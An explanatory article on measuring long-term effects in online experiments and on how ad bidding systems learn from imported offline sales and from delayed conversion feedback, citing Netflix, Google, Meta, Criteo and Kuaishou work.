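A change that raises clicks on a website may not raise purchases, even though people who click more usually also buy more. More sensational headlines, for example, can bring in more clicks and fewer sales. The correlation between the *effects* on clicks and sales may therefore be negative across headline experiments, even when clicks and sales are positively correlated across users. A company choosing which changes to release needs to know the correlation between effects.

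A company can try to learn how effects on clicks relate to effects on sales by plotting each past experiment as a point, with its effect on clicks on one axis and its effect on sales on the other, and fitting a line. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, explain why this fails when the true effects are small compared with the noise in each experiment. Random assignment sometimes puts more of the keen shoppers in the treatment group, which raises both clicks and sales there even if the change did nothing. These chance imbalances pull the correlation across experiments toward the correlation across users.

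For an experiment with n people, split evenly between treatment and control:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across users

The same formula holds for variances, and the slope of the fitted line is the covariance divided by the variance of the effects on clicks. Suppose that, in suitable units, the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with the effects on sales. The true slope is −0.5. With a million people per experiment, let the noise add 1 to the variance and 0.8 to the covariance. The fitted slope is then

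(−0.5 + 0.8) / (1 + 1) = +0.15

The company would conclude that changes that raise clicks also raise sales. With ten million people per experiment, the noise terms are a tenth as large and the slope is −0.42/1.1 ≈ −0.38. Running more experiments of the original size wouldn't help, because the noise terms depend only on the size of each experiment. Sigerson and colleagues suggest exposing the problem by randomly reshuffling who was in which group. This removes any true effects, but the plot still shows a strong relationship between any two metrics that correlate across users.

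At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues plotted the effects on a short-term and a long-term metric for 96 comparisons. When they cut each experiment from 15 million people to one million, the slope became about 50% steeper. They correct for this by estimating the covariance between the two metrics across users, which is easy with so many members, and subtracting its contribution to the covariance between the effects. This reduced the typical error in the covariance between the effects by about 63%, although they measured that error against the same correction applied to the full-sized experiments. Another option is to split each experiment's participants at random into two halves and measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on sales in the other, so that the chance errors in the two effects are no longer correlated.

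### Testing two-week forecasts at Netflix

A company may care less about the exact size of an effect than about whether to release the change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this decision in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, using 1,098 test arms from 200 Netflix experiments on personalisation algorithms. In each arm, Netflix tested a new version against a control group.

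Their outcome was a metric averaged over the 63 days after a member entered the experiment. They predicted it from the same metric on each of the first 14 days, an approach called an *autosurrogate*. They fitted the model to either the same members' data from before the experiment or data from a similar experiment. Their launch rule, which they applied to both the 14-day forecast and the real 63-day result, was to release the new version if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

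The two led to the same decision about 95% of the time. Of the arms that the 63-day result would have launched, the forecast would have launched 65%. This is its *recall*. Of the arms that the forecast would have launched, the 63-day result supported 79%, which is its *precision*. (The paper's abstract calls both figures recall, but its main text calls the 79% precision.)

Agreement can be this high while the forecast misses a third of the winners, because most new versions have no detectable effect. At 63 days, about 79% of the arms showed no significant difference in either direction. The three published percentages fit together if about 100 in every 1,000 arms were worth launching:

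| | 63-day result: launch | 63-day result: don't launch |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day forecast: launch | 65 | 17 |
| 14-day forecast: don't launch | 35 | 883 |

The two methods agree on 948 of these 1,000 arms. But a rule that never launched anything would have a recall of zero and still agree with the 63-day result on 900 of them. An agreement of 95% is therefore a poor measure of how well a forecast finds improvements.

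The 63-day result also contains noise, so a few of the forecast's apparent mistakes may have been correct predictions. But the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average, which guarantees some agreement. Nine weeks is also short compared with the years a subscription business hopes to keep its members.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the lower recall may be worth accepting. At 65% recall, the company would need about 53% more experiments to find the same gains, but cutting a test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. Their argument assumes that extra experiments cost almost nothing and that new ideas would be as good as the old ones. None of the arms that the company would have launched based on the forecast was significantly harmful at 63 days.

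A forecast can also help a company decide which customers to target. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index matched the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month. A policy based on the index improved on the company's existing approach, but policies that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index-based policy and one trained on the true 18-month outcome had little statistical power.

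### What companies do now

Sigerson and colleagues based their 2026 study on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, most of them lasting from three days to three months. Their long-term goals take longer than that to measure, so they extrapolate from short-run effects. When deciding whether to launch, platforms weigh these estimates along with benefits and drawbacks that the metrics don't measure.

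The participants were sceptical of elaborate indices. They found that the short-run effect on the metric they care about, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, is often hard to improve on. This works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, because there are few purchases during a short test and experimenters have to rely on other signs of intent. Participants also said that managers lose trust in a complicated index if nobody can explain why it moved.

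Most workshop participants thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and long run. A Microsoft team looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. But participants also identified exceptions. Some games raise revenue by charging players aggressively and then lose those players. Pricing tests on travel sites can mislead because people book at different times before a trip. The effects of changing the quality or relevance of content can also reverse, which is especially important for systems that learn from clicks.

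Facebook, for example, removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking that a random group of users saw. After one month, the group was more active by most measures and was shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. At YouTube, ranking "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower had cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. The Netflix team's two-week forecast would probably have missed a reversal this slow.

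The low overall rate of reversals is therefore only partly reassuring for a company that uses an optimizer to increase clicks, because the optimizer may select the changes most likely to reverse. The evidence for the low rate is also incomplete. Published cases may exaggerate how common reversals are, since surprising results attract attention. But companies tend to stop clearly harmful tests early, so they seldom learn what those changes would have done in the long run.

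An effect can change a lot in size without reversing. In a Pinterest experiment, notification badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads were in some cases more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Participants disagreed about whether early novelty effects often change decisions. One platform discards the first few days of data to avoid these effects, while others thought the decision would usually be the same.

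Participants agreed that companies should learn the relation between short-term and long-term effects from experiments rather than from historical user records, where confounding is likely. Few companies have enough long experiments. A linear index with ten components needs at least ten, and usually many more for a precise estimate. Two organisations that had tested an index based on historical records reported that its estimated effects correlated strongly with long-term effects. That may be good enough for launch decisions even if the estimated sizes of the effects are wrong. Other participants worried that a precise forecast that later proves wrong would damage trust in the whole approach.

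Participants also disagreed about how widely a single index applies. Most thought that an index learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team working on ranking, but at least one argued that a broader measure could work across several kinds of experiment. A team can test such claims on its own platform with a few long experiments, even if there are too few to build an index from.

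### When the proxy and the main metric disagree

Sometimes a company can observe its main metric during the test, but the metric is so noisy that ordinary experiments rarely detect a change in it. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes to base the decision on a weighted average:

score = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the main metric

The company launches the change if this score is significantly above zero. The best weight a depends on how closely the true effects on the two metrics were correlated in past experiments and on how noisy each metric is. As a test grows, the noise shrinks and weight should shift from the proxy to the main metric, until the proxy would get none in an infinitely large test.

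A company that judges large tests by the proxy alone can make more mistakes than with small ones. Suppose the proxy is clicks, and a change slightly increases them but has no effect on the main metric. A small test will probably miss the extra clicks, but a large one will detect them, and the company will launch a useless change. In Chou's simulations, the rate of such launches rose with the size of the test unless the true effects on the proxy and the main metric were perfectly correlated.

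Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix experiments with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the main metric. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays. Below roughly two million people per arm, the best score used only clicks. It gave plays 48% of the weight at the median size of five million and about 90% at 25 million. In Chou's model of these experiments, the blend gave the highest expected gain in plays at every size. Clicks alone did better than plays alone even at 25 million people per arm.

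These weights are specific to one programme, and its main metric is itself a proxy. Plays are closer than clicks to what Netflix wants, but a member can play many titles this month and still cancel the next. The blend can keep Netflix from launching changes that attract clicks but not plays. To find out whether more plays lead members to stay, Netflix still needs experiments that last long enough to measure retention.

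## How do advertisers send completed sales back to a bidding system?

An advertiser with a sales team records each sale in its own database, so it doesn't have to forecast sales from early measures. In *offline conversion import*, the advertiser sends sales completed outside the website back to the ad platform, which matches each one to the original click.

### One sale from click to bid

Suppose an office manager clicks on the table maker's ad on 1 March and signs a contract on 10 April. The route that Google's *About offline conversion imports* describes has six steps here:

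1. Google gives the click a unique code, the Google Click ID, and passes it to the company's website.
2. The manager fills in the lead form, and the website saves the click ID with the manager's contact details.
3. The company stores both in its customer database, which can be a simple spreadsheet.
4. When the manager signs, the company uploads a row with the click ID, the name of the event ("contract signed"), its date and time, and usually the value of the deal.
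5. Google looks up the click ID and credits the sale to the click of 1 March.
6. The bidding system learns from the sale and adjusts its later bids.

In Google's terms, a *primary* conversion is an event that the bidder should optimize for, while a *secondary* conversion appears in reports but isn't a bidding target.

Google's *Guidelines for importing offline conversions* say that an uploaded sale appears in the account after about three hours, but newer help text, quoted in *Google Ads New Phone Call Conversions & Offline Conversions Details* (Schwartz, 2026), says 24 to 48 hours. A click less than a day old may not be ready for matching, so Google recommends including an extra day's data in each upload. The overlap does no harm because Google ignores a second row with the same click ID, event name and time.

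The 40 days before the contract matter far more than these hours. Google's standard reports count a sale on the date of the click, so the figures for 1 March can still change in April, and recent weeks tend to look worse than they are. To avoid the same error, a bidder needs a model of how many sales are still to come.

### Matching on contact details

The click ID can get lost before the sale. LeadJourney's *Enhanced Conversions (Google Ads)*, a vendor's glossary entry, lists the usual reasons: Safari limits some cookies to seven days, ad blockers remove Google's tracking code, and some people click on a phone but fill in the form on a laptop.

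*Enhanced conversions for leads* adds a second way to match sales to ads. Google's *About enhanced conversions for leads* explains that when someone submits a form, Google's code on the website sends a hashed version of their email address or phone number. A *hash* is a string of characters that a one-way formula computes from the address or number. The same input always gives the same hash, so two parties can compare contact details without exchanging them in readable form. When the lead buys, the company uploads the same hash. Google compares it with the hashes from the lead forms and with those of signed-in users who interacted with the ad.

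Hashes match only if the original text is identical, so the company must first remove stray spaces and convert capital letters to lowercase. A customer who uses a personal address on the form and a work address on the contract may still go unmatched. Google therefore recommends sending every available address and phone number, and continuing to send the click ID.

Meta's version works with the forms built into Facebook and Instagram ads. Each lead gets a Meta ID of 15 to 17 digits, which the advertiser stores and sends back whenever the lead reaches a new stage. Meta's *Conversions API for CRM integration* recommends the system for businesses that can upload data daily and get at least 200 leads a month, so the table maker's 140 would be too few. The stage a business optimizes for should come within 28 days of the lead, and between 1% and 40% of leads should reach it.

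In its *Conversions API FAQ*, Meta also asks advertisers to report every lead and at least two stages, not just sales, so the system can compare leads that bought with leads that didn't. Training then takes one to two months.

### Deadlines

Google keeps a click ID for 90 days, according to its help text in September 2026. For uploads that match on contact details, the limit was 63 days after the last click, as last confirmed in Google's guidelines in June. For sales that take longer, Google suggests reporting an earlier event within the window. If a customer takes 100 days to sign, the table maker can report the qualified lead but not the contract.

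A shorter deadline applies to *attribution*, the division of credit among the ads that a customer clicked on before buying. *Google Ads attribution ignores offline conversions uploaded after 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) states that sales uploaded more than seven days after they happen still appear in standard reports, but the attribution model does not use them. The seven days are counted from the sale, so a company that uploads daily should meet the deadline even if its customers take months to decide. However, Rijo points out that Google's wording is inconsistent, because one sentence refers to the delay in uploading and another to the age of the sale.

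Advertisers should run a new conversion measure alongside the old one before bidding on it. In April 2026, Google's *Upgrade offline conversion import to enhanced conversion for leads* recommended doing this for three conversion cycles or four weeks, whichever is longer. A conversion cycle is the typical time from click to conversion. By October, Google had shortened the period to one to two cycles or four weeks, whichever is longer. For an advertiser with a 40-day cycle, the recommended wait fell from 120 days to between 40 and 80.

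Since 15 June 2026, developers who had not uploaded offline conversions in the previous six months have had to use a newer interface, the Data Manager API, to upload them, according to Google's *Feature deprecations and unversioned changes*.

### Which stage to bid on

Google's *Best practices for generating high-quality leads* advises bidding on a single stage with at least 15 conversions across the account in the last 30 days, ideally one that occurs within seven days of the ad interaction. At the same time, Google's *Calculate conversion values to bid effectively* recommends an action as close as possible to the final sale.

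The table maker's 6 sales a month are too few and too slow to meet the first set of criteria, but its 34 qualified leads a month meet them.

Google's *Journey-aware bidding* says that search campaigns with a target cost per conversion now learn from all of an advertiser's goals, so sales can contribute even when they aren't the bidding target. Dobler's *Google Ads wertet im Smart Bidding die ganze Kundenreise aus* (2026) says that advertisers can't switch this off. For accounts with few sales, Google's Ginny Marvin advises bidding on qualified leads and uploading closed deals as secondary conversions, according to Osmundson's *Marvin* (December 2026). The article's headline says that the bidder can learn from just 10 closed deals a month, which is Google's view of its own product.

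An advertiser that switches to a different sales stage also needs to change its target cost. The table maker pays an average of $71 per lead and $294 per qualified lead. If it switched to qualified leads but left the target at $71, the system could buy few of them. Google's *Stay on Maximize conversions with a Target CPA and change conversion goal* therefore tells advertisers to start from the historical cost of the new goal and to expect a longer transition if conversions are slow. Changing the goal or target also restarts a learning phase of 7 to 14 days, according to help text quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Conversion Measurement Doc Updated With Timing & Data Sources* (2026).

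### Putting a value on each stage

Some bidders aim for a certain value per dollar spent instead of a number of conversions. An advertiser that bids on an early stage then has to estimate what the stage is worth:

value of a stage = chance of closing from that stage × size of the deal

Google's *The lead-to-sale journey* gives an example with deals of $3,200. A marketing qualified lead has passed a first screening, and a sales qualified lead has also passed a check by the sales team.

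| Stage | Number per month | Share reaching the next stage | Days to the next stage | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 4,000 | 5% | 2 | $20 |
| Marketing qualified lead | 200 | 50% | 7 | $400 |
| Sales qualified lead | 100 | 25% | 14 | $800 |
| Closed deal | 25 | – | – | $3,200 |

The total is $80,000 a month at every stage. An advertiser that bid on all four stages at once would count the same money repeatedly, and a customer who completed all four would be counted as $4,420 for a $3,200 deal.

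These values are accurate only if the closing rates behind them are. Suppose the company sells two products, each with 50 sales qualified leads a month, and a new competitor cuts the closing rate for product 2 from 25% to 10%. A lead for product 2 is now worth 0.10 × $3,200 = $320, but the company keeps uploading $800. If the company's target is $4 of value per dollar of advertising, the bidder can pay $200 per lead for either product.

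| | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded value per lead | $800 | $800 |
| Ad cost per lead | $200 | $200 |
| Real value per lead | $800 | $320 |
| Reported return per dollar | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Real return per dollar | $4.00 | $1.60 |

At a profit margin of 50%, each lead for product 2 earns the company $160 before advertising costs but loses it $40 after them. The bidding reports show nothing wrong. Updating the overall average would only partly help. The combined closing rate is now 17.5%, which gives a value of $560 per lead. That is still too high for product 2 and now too low for product 1, so the company needs a separate value for each product.

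A fall this large would soon be noticeable, because product 2 would have about 5 deals a month instead of 12 or 13. A smaller fall, such as from 25% to 20%, could go unnoticed for much longer, because the company would need about 560 leads, or eleven months of data, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The bidder can also cause such a fall by finding cheap leads that pass the sales team's check but seldom buy.

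Google recommends uploading the actual value of each transaction where possible. This avoids the estimate, but in this example a deal takes 23 days to come in, and the bidder learns from 25 deals a month instead of 100 sales qualified leads.

### Refunds and cancellations

Google's *About conversion adjustments* describes two ways an advertiser can correct a sale after uploading it. A *restatement* changes the value of a sale but still counts it as one sale, so it affects only bidders that aim for a return on spending. For example, if a customer returns half an order, restating the sale doesn't affect a bidder with a target cost per sale. A *retraction* removes the sale and affects both kinds of bidder. It can't be undone, but the advertiser can upload the sale again with a slightly different time.

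Google accepts adjustments for up to 55 days after it first records a conversion, according to its *Offline conversion imports FAQs*. If a customer cancels an order on day 60, the order stays in the data as a success. For hotel ads, reports include adjustments made until day 55, but the bidding system ignores any made after seven days. Meta and LinkedIn have no equivalent to these adjustments, according to the vendor Zernio's documentation page, *Adjust already-uploaded conversions (Google only)*.

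The advertiser could instead wait to see whether a sale lasts before reporting it. If the table maker waited 30 days to report the contract of 10 April, it would upload the sale 70 days after the click. That is early enough to match the sale by click ID but too late to match it by contact details.

### Sales that never match

Unlike a delayed sale, an unmatched sale never reaches the bidding system. If every keyword lost the same share of its sales, the keywords' ranking would stay the same and only the apparent cost per sale would rise, but even that can be harmful. ProfitMetrics, a tracking software vendor, warned that an attribution fault could cut reported conversions by 50–60% for customers relying only on its offline imports, and that automated bidding might then reduce their traffic.

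If Google matches a smaller share of one keyword's sales than another's, the ranking of the two keywords can reverse. In the example of keywords A and B, suppose B's buyers often click the ad on a phone and fill in the form at work, so Google matches 40% of B's sales and 90% of A's.

| | Real cost per sale | Share matched | Recorded cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword A | $2,500 | 90% | $2,778 |
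| Keyword B | $1,250 | 40% | $3,125 |

A bidder trained on these records would move money to A, the worse keyword. The upload deadlines have a similar effect. If large orders take four months and small ones take one, only the small ones reach the bidder, and it learns to bid for more of them.

Advertisers can't detect this problem from the overall match rate. A company that uploads all its customers includes many who never clicked on an ad, so Google tells advertisers to expect only some to match and says they can generally ignore the "unknown clicks" error. But the same error can appear for a customer who came through a friend's recommendation and for one who clicked on an ad but later used a different email address. After a successful upload, Google's spam filter and its optional limit of one conversion per click remove more sales.

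The table maker can check part of this itself. Its database shows which sales have a stored click ID, so it can count how many of those sales appear in Google's reports for each keyword. It can't do this for customers whose click ID was lost, and their sales are the most likely to be missing from the reports.

### Does importing sales raise profit?

Google reports that advertisers who added contact details to their click IDs saw a median 10% more conversions than those using the standard import. This figure and the others that Google and its partners cite don't come from independent controlled trials. Better matching alone would increase the number of recorded conversions, even if advertisers sold nothing extra.

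Other figures concern related practices. Google's guide to stage values cites the consultancy BCG for a 20% increase in revenue from using customer data throughout the sales process, a practice that covers much more than uploading sales. Google's *Conversion Values Best Practices* reports that Mitsubishi Motors raised its return on ad spending by 107%, but the company bid on online indicators of offline sales rather than the sales themselves. According to WhatConverts' *ClickCease Value Based Bidding for Lead Gen*, a vendor's blog post, Google found that advertisers who switched from a target cost to a target return increased their conversion value by 14% on average. A bidder that aims for recorded value should produce more of it, and the figure doesn't measure profit.

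A fair trial would randomly assign regions to a bidder trained on leads or one trained on sales, with the same budget for each group. It would compare all sales in the company's own accounts, because matched sales depend on the tracking and include some that would have happened without the ad. In the two-keyword example, $10,000 a month buys 4 sales with the first bidder and 8 with the second. At that budget, the trial would take about six months to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If importing sales raised the monthly sales total from 5 to 6, it would take about seven years. Only advertisers with far more sales than the table maker, or a platform that pooled results from many small advertisers, could measure an improvement of that size.

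## How can a model learn from sales that have not happened yet?

Even if every sale eventually reaches the ad platform, a bidder has to price today's clicks before the outcomes of last week's clicks are all known. Waiting for final labels means learning from an older market. Training on recent clicks avoids that delay but introduces false negatives, because some clicks labeled as non-sales will later lead to sales.

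*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) measured the delays in Criteo's public click log. Half of the sales came more than a day after the click, and 13% came more than two weeks after it. Getting about 90% of the labels right would require waiting at least two weeks, and advertisers change their campaigns often in that time.

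Fresh data with wrong labels can be worse than no fresh data. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, compared a model that had stopped training with one that kept training on new clicks, labelled each click after 15 minutes and never corrected the label. On Criteo's log, the updated model was worse at ranking buyers above non-buyers and much worse at estimating probabilities. On data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, it ranked buyers better than the frozen model did. The difference probably comes from the delays, since 55% of Taobao's sales came within 15 minutes, compared with 35% of Criteo's. (Yasui and colleagues found only 30% within an hour in the Criteo log, so the two teams must have processed it differently.)

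A simple identity describes the problem:

observed rate = eventual rate × share of sales that have already arrived

Suppose 10% of the people who click eventually buy, and 40% of those buyers do so on the first day. The first-day rate is 4%. If buyers start taking longer, so that only 20% buy on the first day, the rate falls to 2%. A bidder that pays in proportion to the first-day rate would halve its bids, although just as many people will buy. Multiplying the first-day rate by 2.5 gave the correct 10% before the change, but now gives 5%. The bidder therefore has to estimate how long buyers take as well as how many people will buy.

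### Estimating the rate and the delay together

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced a model that does both. Let p be the chance that a click eventually leads to a sale. Among eventual buyers, the model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the chance that a buyer still hasn't bought after a days is e^(−λa). Each click then contributes one of two probabilities:

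- sale after d days: p × λe^(−λd)
- no sale so far, a days after the click: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The expression for a click without a sale adds the probability that the person will never buy to the probability that the person will buy but hasn't yet. For a new click, a is zero and the expression equals 1 whatever p is, so the missing sale has no effect on the estimate. As the click ages, e^(−λa) shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches 1 − p, which is what an ordinary model would use for a click that will never lead to a sale.

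Multiplying these probabilities over all clicks gives the likelihood of the data. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, write out its logarithm, which in simplified notation is

log-likelihood = sum over sales of [log p + log λ − λd] + sum over other clicks of log[1 − p + p e^(−λa)]

The program looks for the values of p and λ that maximize this. In the full model, p and λ differ from click to click, and the program learns how both depend on the user and the ad.

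The timing of early sales can help estimate how many are still to come. Suppose 1,000 similar clicks are two days old and brought 40 sales on the first day and 24 on the second. If delays are exponential, daily sales fall by the same proportion each day, here to 60% of the previous day's sales. After two days, 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the sales have arrived, so the eventual total is 64/0.64 = 100, or 10% of clicks. Now suppose the clicks brought 20 sales on the first day and 16 on the second. Daily sales fall to only 80% of the previous day's, so 36% have arrived and the eventual total is again 36/0.36 = 100. Under this model, the lower two-day count is due to slower buyers, so the bidder does not change its bids.

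The model also gives the chance that a click without a sale will still lead to one:

p e^(−λa) / (1 − p + p e^(−λa))

With the faster buyers, the chance that a pending click will still become a sale is 6.25% after one day, 0.9% after five days and less than 0.1% after ten. One method, from Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, uses these chances directly to fit the model. It estimates the chance for every pending click, then refits the model, counting a click with a 6.25% chance as 6.25% of a sale and 93.75% of a failure. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

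The weakness of this method is that it assumes an exponential curve to predict later sales from early ones. In Criteo's log, the number of sales at each delay rises and falls in a 24-hour cycle, because people shop at certain times of day. Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, add that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and can change over time. In the example above, if a quarter of the buyers waited for payday, you couldn't tell from the first two days' sales. Yoshikawa and Imai drop the exponential assumption. They place a series of points along the time axis and learn how likely the remaining buyers are to buy around each one, so the curve can take almost any shape.

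Chapelle's likelihood is also slow to maximise. Safari and colleagues use a shortcut based on the identity. They train an ordinary model that counts every missing sale as a failure. This training is quick, and the model in effect estimates p times the share of sales that have arrived. They estimate that share separately and then solve for p.

### Reweighting the labels

Yasui and colleagues use *importance weighting*, which keeps the ordinary model but changes how much each record counts. For example, 1,000 day-old clicks might include 40 that have already led to a sale, 60 that will do so later, and 900 that never will. Counting each recorded sale 100/40 = 2.5 times and each of the other 960 clicks 900/960 = 0.9375 times gives weighted totals of 100 sales and 900 failures, which match the eventual outcomes.

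To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues pretend that their data ended earlier, for example a week ago, and check which clicks without a sale by then have had one since. They use these records to train two models. One predicts how likely a sale is to have arrived by the time a click reaches a given age, and the other predicts how likely a click without a sale is to never lead to one. The method doesn't require a particular delay curve. On Criteo's data, its probability estimates had a 1.5% lower error than those of Chapelle's model, though it didn't rank clicks significantly better. It took about 2 hours to train, compared with 140 for Chapelle's model.

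The weights describe how fast people bought a week or more ago. If buyers have slowed down since then, so that only 20 of the 100 sales arrive on the first day, the old weights turn 20 sales and 980 clicks without a sale into an estimated rate of 5.2%. The bidder would still cut its bids almost in half. Also, when a late sale comes in, the method doesn't go back to the click it has already used.

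Some other methods do revisit a click when its sale arrives. In *fake negative weighting*, which Ktena and colleagues proposed in 2019, every click enters training immediately as a failure. If a sale follows, the same click enters again as a success. Once all sales are in, the 1,000 clicks have produced 1,000 failures and 100 successes, and small weights correct for the extra records. But until a sale arrives, the future buyer counts as a failure. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that this does the most harm at the start of a promotion, when clicks surge and most of the sales are still to come.

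Yang and colleagues therefore wait a short time before labelling a click, and add later sales as they happen. The wait can depend on the product, since people take longer to decide on expensive goods. Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate but the data older, and their method lets the operator choose the balance.

Gu and colleagues pointed out that if only late sales enter training a second time, the kinds of clicks that lead to late sales become more common in the training data than in real traffic. Their method, DEFER, also repeats clicks that ended without a sale, once the deadline for a sale has passed. Every click then appears twice, first with its early label and later with its final one, so the mix of clicks matches real traffic.

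The table shows how each method treats the 1,000 clicks after all the sales have arrived. The methods that include a waiting time wait one day.

| Training records | Successes | Failures | Rate before weighting | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label after a day, no later correction | 40 | 960 | 4.0% | 2.5 | 0.938 |
| Label at once, add every sale | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 1.1 | 0.99 |
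| Label after a day, add late sales | 100 | 960 | 9.4% | 1.06 | 0.994 |
| Label after a day, repeat every click with its final label | 140 | 1,860 | 7.0% | 1.43 | 0.968 |

With the right weights, every row gives 10%. In practice the system has to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates usually matter less for a method that needs smaller corrections.

Gu and colleagues compared the last three approaches on Criteo's log. They took the gap in ranking accuracy between a model that had stopped training and an "oracle" that knew the final labels in advance, and measured how much of it each approach closed. Fake negative weighting closed 77%, Yang and colleagues' method 84% and DEFER 90%. Repeating every click requires storing it until the deadline. But DEFER worked about as well when it treated a click with no sale after three days as a final failure, even though Criteo's sales can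 take a month.

### One prediction per waiting time

Some companies retrain their models once a day or once a week, so they can't add each sale as it arrives. Gu and colleagues built a model with several outputs for these companies. With a seven-day deadline, for example, one output predicts whether a sale will ever happen, and the others predict whether it will happen within one, three or five days. A four-day-old click can train the one-day and three-day outputs, because their answers are already known, but not the five-day output.

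Each short-term output is a product, as in the identity:

P(sale within 3 days) = P(sale at all) × P(within 3 days, given a sale)

Training the three-day output therefore also updates the estimate of whether a sale will happen at all, so the model can learn from a recent click without guessing its final label. In an online test at Alibaba, where the outcome was a purchase within seven days, this raised the conversion rate by 6%. Tejera Vicente and colleagues' method also avoids guessing, by counting a window as a "no" only after it has fully elapsed.

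### Separate lessons from clicks and sales

A short-term sales rate can fall because fewer people will buy or because buyers take longer, and a system that learns both from the same records can confuse the two. *TWICE*, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou published in July 2026, describes a model that predicts whether a click will lead to a sale within 30 days. The model uses separate streams of data to learn whether people will buy and how long they take.

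One stream consists of recent clicks. Each click enters it once, an hour after it happens, with a label for whether a sale came within that hour. The model predicts this label as

P(sale within an hour) = P(sale within 30 days) × share of those sales that come within an hour

While training on clicks, the system holds the share fixed and adjusts only the 30-day probability. The other stream is sales, which arrive up to 30 days after the click and update only the delay model, which supplies the share. In a test where arriving sales could also change the 30-day probability, predictions got worse, although the delay estimates hardly changed.

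Estimating the delay between click and sale from the sales that arrive each day introduces a new bias. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the day they click and half on the next day. Yesterday 1,000 people clicked, today 3,000 did, and 10% of each group will buy. Today's sales then consist of 150 from today's clicks and 50 from yesterday's. Because today had more clicks, 75% of buyers appear to buy on the same day, when the true share is 50%. A bidder that saw a same-day purchase rate of 5% and divided it by 75% would estimate an eventual rate of 6.7% instead of 10%.

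Kuaishou's system corrects this by comparing the sales with the number of buyers it expected from each day's clicks. It expected 300 buyers from today's clicks and 100 from yesterday's. Both 150/300 and 50/100 are one half, so the delays are evenly split after all. In general, with delay intervals of equal length:

chance that an arriving sale has delay k = (expected buyers among clicks of age k × share of buyers with delay k) / (the same product, summed over all delays)

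The system chooses the shares that best fit the delays of the sales it has seen. It calculates the expected number of buyers by adding up the 30-day probabilities that the model assigned to the clicks when they happened. It uses this sum instead of the simpler raw click count because a hundred clicks from keen shoppers produce more late sales than a hundred accidental ones. In the tests, correcting with raw counts improved the predictions, and correcting with expected buyers improved them more.

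The delay model uses only ten coarse characteristics, such as the type of conversion, the device and the hour of the click. If it used every detail, almost every click would be in its own group, with no others to compare it with.

The correction is exact only if the expected numbers of buyers are right on average and delays within each group stay stable for the whole 30 days. Errors in the expected numbers cancel out if they are all too high by the same percentage, but not if the model overrates this week's clicks and not last week's. A sudden slowdown among buyers, as in the first example, violates the assumption of stable delays. The delay model updates every hour, but it can adjust only as the slower sales come in.

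Kuaishou's researchers used Criteo's data to measure the gap in prediction error between a model trained on uncorrected one-hour labels and an oracle, and how much of it each method closed. Chapelle's model closed 24%, Yasui and colleagues' weighting 43%, Yang and colleagues' method 54%, the best competitor 70% and TWICE 90%. TWICE's lead over the best competitor in ranking accuracy was negligible for sales within an hour but grew steadily with the delay, as expected from its design.

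The most important evidence is an eight-day test on 10% of the traffic in the advertising system of Kwai, one of Kuaishou's apps. The researchers compared TWICE with the model already in use, an improved version of Yasui and colleagues' weighting, and waited 30 days for the results to mature. Conversions rose by 2.061% and advertising revenue by 1.858%, both statistically significant. These gains are small, but the old model already corrected for delay. The old model predicted 3.9% fewer conversions than occurred, while TWICE predicted 1% fewer. Preparing the data for each hourly update took 25 minutes with TWICE, up from 20. Kuaishou has since switched all of its traffic to the new system.

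### Outcomes that reverse or grow

TWICE uses only the first sale after each click, and Chapelle's model assumes that a sale is permanent. But some online customers buy again, and some return goods. Two papers from Xiamen University and Alibaba, both published in January 2026, address these cases using data from Taobao.

Because of refunds, an early count of sales can be too low or too high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clicks lead to a purchase and 30 of the buyers later get a refund, leaving 70 lasting sales. After one day there may be 40 purchases and 5 refunds, so the net count of 35 is too low. After ten days there may be 98 purchases and 12 refunds, so the net count of 86 is too high. A method that only scales up early counts would make the ten-day error worse.

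*Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* compares two ways of predicting lasting sales. A model can predict them directly, or it can predict purchases and refunds separately and combine them:

P(lasting sale) = P(purchase) × (1 − P(refund, given a purchase))

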